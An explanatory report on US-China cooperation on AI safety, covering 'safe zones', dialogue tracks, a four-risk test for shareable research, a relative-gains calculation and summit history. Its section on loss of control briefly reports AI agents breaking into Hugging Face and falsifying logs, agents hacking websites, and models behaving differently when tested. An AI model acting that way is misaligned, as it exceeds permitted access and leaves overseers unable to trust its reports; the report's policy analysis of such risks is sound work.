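# "Safe zones" for AI cooperation between rival powers, and whether dialogue can last

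## What is a "safe zone" for AI cooperation, and why would rivals want one?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts the other's access to its technology. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create an incident channel through which the two governments would tell each other about serious AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". On November 16, as Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in data centres in Malaysia,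 Thailand and other third countries, as bdnews24 reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall models from the American company Anthropic, citing security flaws, while US agencies barred Chinese models from government systems.

A "safe zone" is one way of living with that contradiction. The term has no official definition, and advocates of the idea often use other words for it. A working definition is a limited set of AI safety issues on which rivals agree to keep cooperating while they compete elsewhere. This requires three things. The first is a defined list of issues, so that both rivals know what the zone covers. The second is a standing forum with a fixed mandate, named participants and regular meetings, because a one-off summit leaves nobody responsible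 for the follow-up. The third is insulation, meaning that the dialogue continues when disputes over trade, chips or Taiwan get worse.

The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop of the China newsletter Sinocism drafted with the AI model Astra, comes close to this definition without using the term. It calls for a permanent forum of senior officials that would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups active between meetings. The forum would cover risks that meet three conditions: both countries are vulnerable, neither can fully protect itself alone, and both want to prevent the harm even as competitors. These tests are useful, but the proposed agenda applies them loosely, since it runs from nuclear command to job losses and ends with an open-ended "other areas". Bishop doubts that the politics will allow the forum to exist.

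Insulation is the hardest of the three parts to write down, and the two sides want it for different reasons. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that talks on existential risks must be kept separate from the economic contest, or those risks will become bargaining chips. This is usually called linkage, where one side makes progress on one issue, or its participation in talks, depend on another issue. Beijing has a different worry. The same article cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A safe zone that reassured only Washington would therefore do little for Beijing, which would also want some assurance that what it says about safety won't be used to justify export controls.

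### Who talks, and how closely they work together

Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also defines frontier models by their danger, as models that could be capable enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Regulators need a measurable threshold, and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill all set thresholds near 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It suggests a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international reference, combined with a test of the model's capabilities. The range would need regular review because better algorithms let developers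 reach the same capabilities with less computation.

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials, such as the first US-China governmental meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track 2 is for private experts only. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a current Track 2 example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. They are modeled on the Pugwash Conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Because Track 2 participants cannot bind their governments, they can try out ideas that an official could not safely raise. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that unofficial talks are still useful after official ones start, because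 they can deepen the official track and bring in scientists and companies.

Dialogues differ in how closely the parties work together, as well as in who takes part. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, as in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, where ministers from 27 nations and the European Union declared a shared intent on AI without undertaking any joint work. "Collaboration" is the joint pursuit of a shared goal, as when the American and British AI Safety Institutes ran a safety testing exercise together. "Cooperation" covers both. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction matters here because coordination requires much less of a rival.

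The best-known US-China understanding on AI is an example of coordination. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, while each had its own reasons for the policy. Agreeing therefore required little concession from either side, which makes the episode weak evidence that either would accept a restraint it did not already want. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes an approach that would also require little concession, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would strengthen safety at home, and the two would exchange limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

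### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

States have often worked with their enemies on sensitive technology, and Bucknall and colleagues identify four reasons for doing so from that record. One is that some risks cannot be managed by one government alone. For example, criminals use cryptocurrency to launder money across borders, so American and Chinese authorities agreed to combat the practice together.

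Rivals may also want a safe zone because the leader in a technology can gain by sharing some of it. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that similar sharing ran into trouble with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it, because Washington had no history of engagement with them on the subject. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that more complex safety technologies take more trust and hands-on technical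 work to transfer, because each side risks exposing something sensitive. Some AI safety knowledge is as simple as a checklist, but the permissive action link is a poor guide to sharing knowledge that is closely tied to how a company's best model works.

Rivals also cooperate for stability, to lower the chance that one misreads the other. The Open Skies Treaty made military activity more predictable by letting countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory. The remaining reason is to share costs, as the United States and Russia did by combining their capabilities in the International Space Station, a project too expensive for one country to take on comfortably. This reason seems the least relevant to AI, since American and Chinese developers already pay for frontier models separately.

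Three papers make the self-interested case for AI cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange across several regions, similarly argues that countries and companies that see themselves as competitors still gain from sharing certain safety research. Martin and Kelly (2026) go much further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

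However, governments also consider how much they gain compared with a rival, which international relations theorists call relative gains. Trump spoke in those terms after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he added that the United States would not put on the brakes. His remarks come close to flatly rejecting the restraint that Martin and Kelly recommend, but they less clearly reject a safe zone, which does not require anyone to slow down. Bucknall and colleagues also attach conditions to sharing. They argue that a technique that keeps an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval could go to a rival if it lowers the overall risk and reveals nothing sensitive. Trump's government agreed to the incident channel at the same summit,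 so his objection evidently has exceptions.

Researchers have been less cautious than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American authors in AI safety. Most American safety papers, though, have no foreign co-author.

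### Which AI risks cross borders

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio and backed by 29 governments, sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes using these categories to frame the US-China dialogue.

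Xiao uses "misuse" to mean harm by people outside government, such as terrorists who design a pathogen with a model's help or criminals who use one to attack a power grid. The attackers, the model and the victims can be in three different countries. Xiao thinks misuse offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, because neither government wants such people to succeed.

Malfunction covers systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, up to loss of control. This has already happened across a border on a small scale. OpenAI, an American company, acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if an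 agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Xiao also fears that a government with little time or trust will mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate.

Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through a whole society. Xiao lists effects on children, education and employment, and thinks this may be the least politically sensitive category. But the case for needing a rival's help is also weakest here. Each government can write its own rules on chatbots for children, although a financial crash would spread from one country to the other.

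If misuse means only misuse by private actors, the grouping leaves out states' misuse of AI against each other. GCSP's article names four dangers on which the major powers are converging: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It notes that hostile governments already use frontier models to automate cyberattacks.

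Researchers disagree about whether Beijing and Washington fear the same things. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and experts and found people in both countries worried about runaway self-improvement and systems that escape control. They looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in both countries but not how common they are. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social instability and expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off. He finds a narrower overlap, in concerns about cyberattacks and runaway systems. An agenda based only on American fears would probably get little support in Beijing.

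### Why the discussion centres on two countries

The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But Chan describes the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as the best American ones, though Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, therefore treat cooperation between the United States and China as crucial to governing AI anywhere.

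Other countries have reasons to object to that focus. They bear the same risks, and many have already acted. The European Union imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models, South Korea has an AI law, and the United Arab Emirates has a framework for frontier risks. India and much of the Global South prioritize the question of who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, tried to address both concerns at a meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026. In the transcript, published by the institute as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he calls guardrails against AI risks a mutual interest of the United States and China, and says the two countries should also work together to narrow the gap between countries that have powerful AI and those that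 do not.

### The issues that need cooperation most

Many of the dangers the two governments share are also things they suspect each other of. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Xiao and Chan both see room for cooperation on them, yet MacCarthy reports that American officials restrict the release of US models partly for fear that someone in China will use them against American infrastructure, and that China's leaders have the same fear about the United States. Loss of control is a similar problem, because discussing it seriously would touch on what each side's strongest systems can do. Child protection and retraining for workers are far easier to discuss, but they largely fail Bishop's test that neither country can protect itself alone. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* polled veterans of official and unofficial dialogues on twelve possible topics, asking them to score feasibility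 and value separately. This makes sense because a topic can do well on one and badly on the other.

Fu Ying, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, counts geopolitical interference among the safety concerns. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, observes that the need for cooperation has grown while the incentives for it have weakened. He is encouraged by the first meeting of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985, as an example of dialogue that began before trust existed. Xiao is less sure that dialogue can come first, arguing that official progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence and that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

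Washington did the opposite in November by issuing the chip rule the week of the Shenzhen summit. The presidents still met. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would check it.

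## Which AI safety topics could rivals work on without handing over an advantage?

Research that makes AI safer often makes it more useful too, so a government that shares safety work may strengthen its rival. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes it a better assistant. According to RAND, it can also instil Chinese Communist Party ideology as readily as values that Americans would support. Rivals who want a safe zone therefore need topics where sharing research improves safety a lot and gives the other side little other advantage.

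### The four-risk test

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to choose such topics. They assess four areas of research against four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival.

Joint work on AI safety can advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, and some projects may carry so much of this risk that a state should not pursue them even alone. It can also advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to a state that is ahead. A third risk is exposing sensitive information outside AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate how badly AI-assisted hackers could damage a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail. Finally, a rival can use cooperation to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

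The four research areas are verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification covers technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including companies' safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the shared software and computers that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives the ratings and the main reason for each.

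| Research area | Advances dangerous capabilities worldwide | Advances the rival's capabilities in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system without improving the system | Minimal: the parties can limit checks to properties they both know about | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may require hardware details | Minimal to moderate: a hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
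| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can cover only what both sides already know | Minimal: the parties can leave out national security matters | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, though states can bend standards to their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use the tools too, though its partners may notice | Moderate: it may reveal details of existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
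| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways to draw out a model's best performance | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: biological, chemical and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give the rival access to a model |

No topic is rated worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say the weaker scores for infrastructure and evaluations are no reason to avoid those topics altogether. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on reasoning and examples. They leave out the benefits of cooperation, which were outside the paper's scope, so a harmless topic could score well without being very useful.

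Protocols are the least likely to hand over an advantage because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without either seeing the other's models. They could also set standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while each company kept its defences secret. Countries have done something similar for cryptography through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The remaining danger is that standards could be abused for political ends. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that this has given Chinese actors cover to impose on foreign companies standards that Chinese firms had largely pushed through a UN telecommunications body. They regard such abuse as the exception.

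Verification also suits cooperation between rivals, because the parties can decide in advance what a check will reveal. Confirming a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, exposes much less than finding out what data it used. Members of the Open Skies Treaty likewise agreed in advance on the resolution of the sensors. Developing verification tools jointly also helps because a government is more likely to trust a tool that its own experts helped to build. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

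This good rating applies to joint research on verification. Using the results could be much more intrusive, since an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the unintended release of sensitive information a central obstacle to many forms of verification, and treats the design of checks that reveal less as a major research problem. Few verification tools are ready to use. Methods for checking the use of computing hardware are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for large language models.

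### How evaluations and interpretability work can feed capabilities

Evaluations score worse than protocols mainly because a good test of a dangerous capability has to bring that capability out. Bucknall and colleagues cite the technique of telling a language model to "think step by step", which substantially improved performance on many tasks. Testers use it to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and some developers have built it into their products. A developer can also use a test as a training target. RAND warned in January 2025 that a country could use an evaluation of hacking skill to train a model to hack.

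RAND has a similar concern about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It is mainly meant to give people grounds for trusting a system, but in a few cases its findings have inspired changes to the basic design of models that made the models more efficient. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

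Even a technique with no such use can increase risk by making people bolder. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may let a driver go faster. American policymakers declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. China might likewise put a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system into a military role where a failure could start a crisis.

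RAND accepts much of the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. The current gap is roughly that size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Chinese companies release almost all their models in this form. With a gap this small, there are fewer secrets left to leak, but each leak could close a larger share of it.

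RAND proposes discussing how to manage AI and leaving out most technical methods. Suitable topics include risk management frameworks, the "red lines" at which a model's behaviour should cause greater concern, and practical lessons from running a safety institute. The United States would also have something to learn, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still only discussing. These topics could make China bolder in using AI, as RAND admits, but they are much less likely to reveal the most sensitive technical details.

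### A worked example of relative gains

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these side effects matter so much to a government that worries about relative gains. Suppose two rival countries each face a 5 percent chance every year of an AI accident that would cause them a loss of 1,000. The expected loss for each is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 a year. If the leading country shares a safety technique that cuts the risk to 4 percent, the expected loss falls to 40, so each country is better off by 10 a year.

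A leader that cared only about its own gain would share the technique. But suppose it subtracts half of everything the rival gains, and that the technique also gives the rival a capability gain, *g*. The net value of sharing to the leader is then:

10 − 0.5(10 + *g*) = 5 − 0.5*g*

If *g* is 4, the leader's net value from sharing is 3, so it should share. If *g* is 12, the net value is −1, so it should refuse, even though sharing would still make its own accidents less likely. The leader breaks even when *g* is 10. The rival gains 10 + *g*, and if it also subtracts half of the leader's gain of 10, it is left with 5 + *g*, which is positive however large *g* becomes. This helps explain why the leader is usually the one that hesitates.

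The result depends heavily on how much the leader minds the rival's gains. Sharing is worthwhile until *g* reaches 30 if the leader subtracts only a quarter of those gains, but it can never be worth more than zero if the leader subtracts all of them. The seatbelt problem can also reduce the value of sharing. If the rival responds to the technique by using AI in riskier places, the chance of an accident might fall by only a tenth for both countries. Each would then gain 5, and with *g* at 4 the net value to the leader would drop from 3 to 0.5.

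Diplomats cannot easily change a government's attitude to its rival, but they can choose which topics to discuss, largely to keep *g* small. Nobody has measured *g* for a real topic. The first two risks in Bucknall and colleagues' proposed test are a rough guide to its size. The leader would also have to subtract the harm from exposed secrets and sabotage.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

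A topic with a small *g* is still a poor choice if one of the governments does not consider it a problem. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

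The researchers went through each document line by line and marked 430 passages that dealt with particular risks or ways of governing AI, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. Two authors then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. The two resolved their disagreements by discussion. The study gives no statistical measure of how consistently its researchers classified the passages.

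Among the risks, both countries agreed most strongly on unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the AI they were dealing with. They also strongly supported consulting companies and outside experts, and using AI to improve safety, for example by finding cyber threats. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, watermarking and several other subjects. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

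The countries therefore agreed most about ordinary product quality, where they need each other least. Their views on dangers that cross borders were harder to match. Both worried about chemical and biological weapons, but in its model tests, a Chinese state-linked institute treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration focused on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss certain subjects and still give a skilled person useful help with a weapon.

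Both governments have changed their positions since then. A Chinese standards committee had mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later one. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the committee's newer safety framework lists the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. Trump has rescinded the Biden order, which supplied much of the study's evidence, but Xiao writes that an executive order and a memorandum Trump issued in June 2026 emphasise cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and malicious use. The agreement about misuse has probably lasted better than the agreement about bias.

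Siddiqui and colleagues match topics to the people best placed to discuss them:

- Governments should discuss how to test models for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced AI, including stolen model weights, away from non-state groups.
- Standards bodies such as ISO should deal with the reliability of commercial products and leave national security out.
- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on labels showing where digital content came from, should involve Chinese companies.
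- Private experts in Track 2 talks should compare newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

Testing is central to the proposed government talks, although Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as one of the harder areas. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, and their findings are compatible because countries can share an interest in testing even if working on it together is risky. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the subjects the countries agree on are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

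### Biological misuse and cyber incidents

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. It compares the safety research that competitors could share to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus exchange information. But Boeing and Airbus do not expect to fight a war with each other, so rival states need a stricter test of which research is safe to share.

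Biological misuse by terrorists passes that test best. In a joint statement, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for closer cooperation against it. They want both countries to pursue mandatory screening, in which companies that make DNA and RNA to order check who their customers are and what they are buying. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety also recommended international coordination on screening. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined an open letter asking the United States to require it. Screening is attractive, ChinaTalk explains, because AI may help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but the design is harmless until somebody makes it. Since the checks take place at the company that makes the DNA, neither country has to share anything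 about its models, so *g* in the worked example would be close to zero.

Other work on biological risk is more sensitive. A serious test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires specialists who know how to build one, and their questions may reveal part of what they know. Biology also stops being a low-conflict topic if governments move from discussing private criminals and terrorists to asking about each other's laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal system for verifying compliance.

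With cyber incidents, it matters whether the harm was accidental or deliberate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests the US and China might notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Neither government gains from being blamed for an attack it did not order, so a warning about an accident could benefit both, though it might also reveal something about the system that failed.

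Attempts to limit deliberate attacks are much more contentious, even when the proposals sound technical. Xiao suggests identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure and writing voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Such lists would restrict the governments' own hackers as well as criminals, and a detailed list of protected sites could show a rival where an attack would do the most damage. Reports of software flaws can also cause trouble. After China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

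An AI model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit, which makes *g* very large. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it gave selected organisations access to strengthen their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Brookings acknowledges that Chinese institutions could use such models for defence, but considers the idea too politically toxic in Washington to belong on the agenda. Faster ways to distribute repairs once someone has found a flaw would be a safer subject for cooperation, and the Singapore Consensus includes them among its priorities.

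### Model testing and loss of control

Model testing is already on the official agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brookings calls testing protocols and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, a key subject for the talks. It would also have the talks cover techniques for making models do what users intend and for keeping them inside safe environments. RAND, another American advocate of engagement, would be wary of sharing much of this.

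The disagreement is easier to resolve if we divide "testing" into its parts. Governments can compare when developers should test, who should do it and how they should report the results without revealing how to get the best performance from a model. They can also share general testing software, such as Inspect, built by Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, built by a Singaporean foundation. Bucknall and colleagues think such high-level tools are unlikely to expose sensitive national infrastructure. Sharing the actual questions in a test for biological or hacking skills, or access to an unreleased model, is far more sensitive.

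Another promising subject is whether tests can be trusted. A model may score too highly because its training data included the test questions. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found so many signs of this in one Claude model that it could not rely on its results as evidence of how well the model was aligned. Better methods would help every country that relies on such tests. Chinese and American researchers could also check how models behave in each other's languages, where each side has knowledge the other lacks.

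Political content would remain a source of conflict. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities relevant to national security. If the two countries tried to agree on a common list of harmful outputs, American officials could end up negotiating over censorship. The same problem could affect Xiao's proposal for coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, since the governments disagree about what counts as disinformation.

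Loss of control looks at first like the topic on which rivals' interests align most closely. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) includes it among the technical risks that neither country can address alone. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent has named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a subject for shared protocols. VOA describes a recent incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Xiao reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident.

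Cooperating on AI control is difficult because, as with RLHF, the work comes close to the most valuable knowledge a company has. The Singapore Consensus recommends measuring how far AI has automated AI research, and giving outside authorities some knowledge of the powerful systems that companies use internally. Those measures would help people notice a loss of control early, but they would also reveal to a rival how fast the leading companies are advancing.

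Some safety work is easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing the systems that monitor a model is less risky than testing the model itself. Governments could also agree on red lines, such as a model copying itself without permission, and still keep secret how their companies prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that research by one country alone could make every country safer. Publishing such research needs no agreement between governments, though it does not solve the problem of techniques that also improve capabilities. The paper also recommends inviting Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step.

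### Ranking topics by sensitivity

Chinese scholars tend to rank topics by how politically sensitive they are. Xiao would start with misuse by non-state groups, then address malfunctions. Sun places nuclear weapons and other strategic systems among the most sensitive topics. He expects little transparency about them soon and recommends that the two countries seek cooperation in less sensitive areas. On military matters, he would build on existing statements of principle before attempting technical cooperation.

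A topic can be politically easy and still hand over an advantage. Sun proposes joint work on climate monitoring, disaster forecasting and public health, and says that sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms could help poorer countries catch up. Few people would object to those aims, but an American official who cared about relative gains might see more risk in sharing algorithms than in discussing how to screen DNA orders.

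The order below reflects both political sensitivity and the likely size of *g*. It is a judgement based on the arguments above, and it could change if either government changes its policy.

| Sensitivity | Topics | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Screening DNA orders; common definitions of AI incidents; procedures for testing and reporting | Little or no information about models changes hands |
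| Fairly low | Research on verification; reliability of tests; labels for AI-generated content | The parties can limit what they share, but some tools need technical detail |
| Medium | Systems for monitoring AI agents; security of open-weight models; repair of software flaws | The aims are shared, but the work can touch on commercial or security interests |
| High | Tests for biological or hacking skills; interpretability; training methods that make models follow instructions | The same knowledge can improve capabilities or help an attacker |
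| Very high | Access to unreleased models; details of critical infrastructure; nuclear and other military systems | A rival could gain a direct strategic advantage |

Open-weight models show how quickly a topic can move from safe to contested. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The Singapore Consensus therefore regards managing the misuse of these models as a shared international interest. It recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard that is hardest for users to remove. Brookings agrees that the security of open models would suit joint technical work, but warns that if Washington used the talks to press China to restrict its open models, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Such pressure would also contradict the US government's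 own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages open models for their "geostrategic value".

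## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed on AI so far?

American and Chinese presidents have reached some understanding about AI at five summits since November 2023, and most of the time they agreed to talk. The evidence comes mainly from readouts, the accounts of a meeting that each government publishes. The two readouts of a summit often differ, and American officials have also described agreements that neither government put in writing. Such agreements are worth less because the other side can deny them or never mention them again.

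### Biden, Xi and the single meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* compares the two sides' accounts. According to the White House, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote only that the two countries would cooperate more in several areas, including a dialogue on AI. Brookings warned that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons, and that the two sides might end up airing grievances unless they settled on a few specific problems. It expected trouble if officials used the talks to argue about American chip controls or Chinese surveillance.

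The two governments held the dialogue once, in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the Chinese agencies that supported the talks, including the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. According to Sun, the agenda covered the risks of AI, global governance and other issues of mutual concern.

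The delegations reflected different aims. Geopolitechs suggests that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate dialogues. In their readouts, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

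No second round followed. The mismatch in Geneva is probably part of the reason, since technology officials could not ease the restrictions that the Chinese complained about, and diplomats who manage the whole relationship had less to offer on testing models. The timing was also poor, because Biden had eight months left in office and the Trump administration fought a trade war with China in 2025. Sun writes that the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments, which is hard to reconcile with the two years of official silence that followed.

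At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House added that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government repeated the commitment in its own summary, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports. It is still the only substantive restraint on AI that both governments have put in writing.

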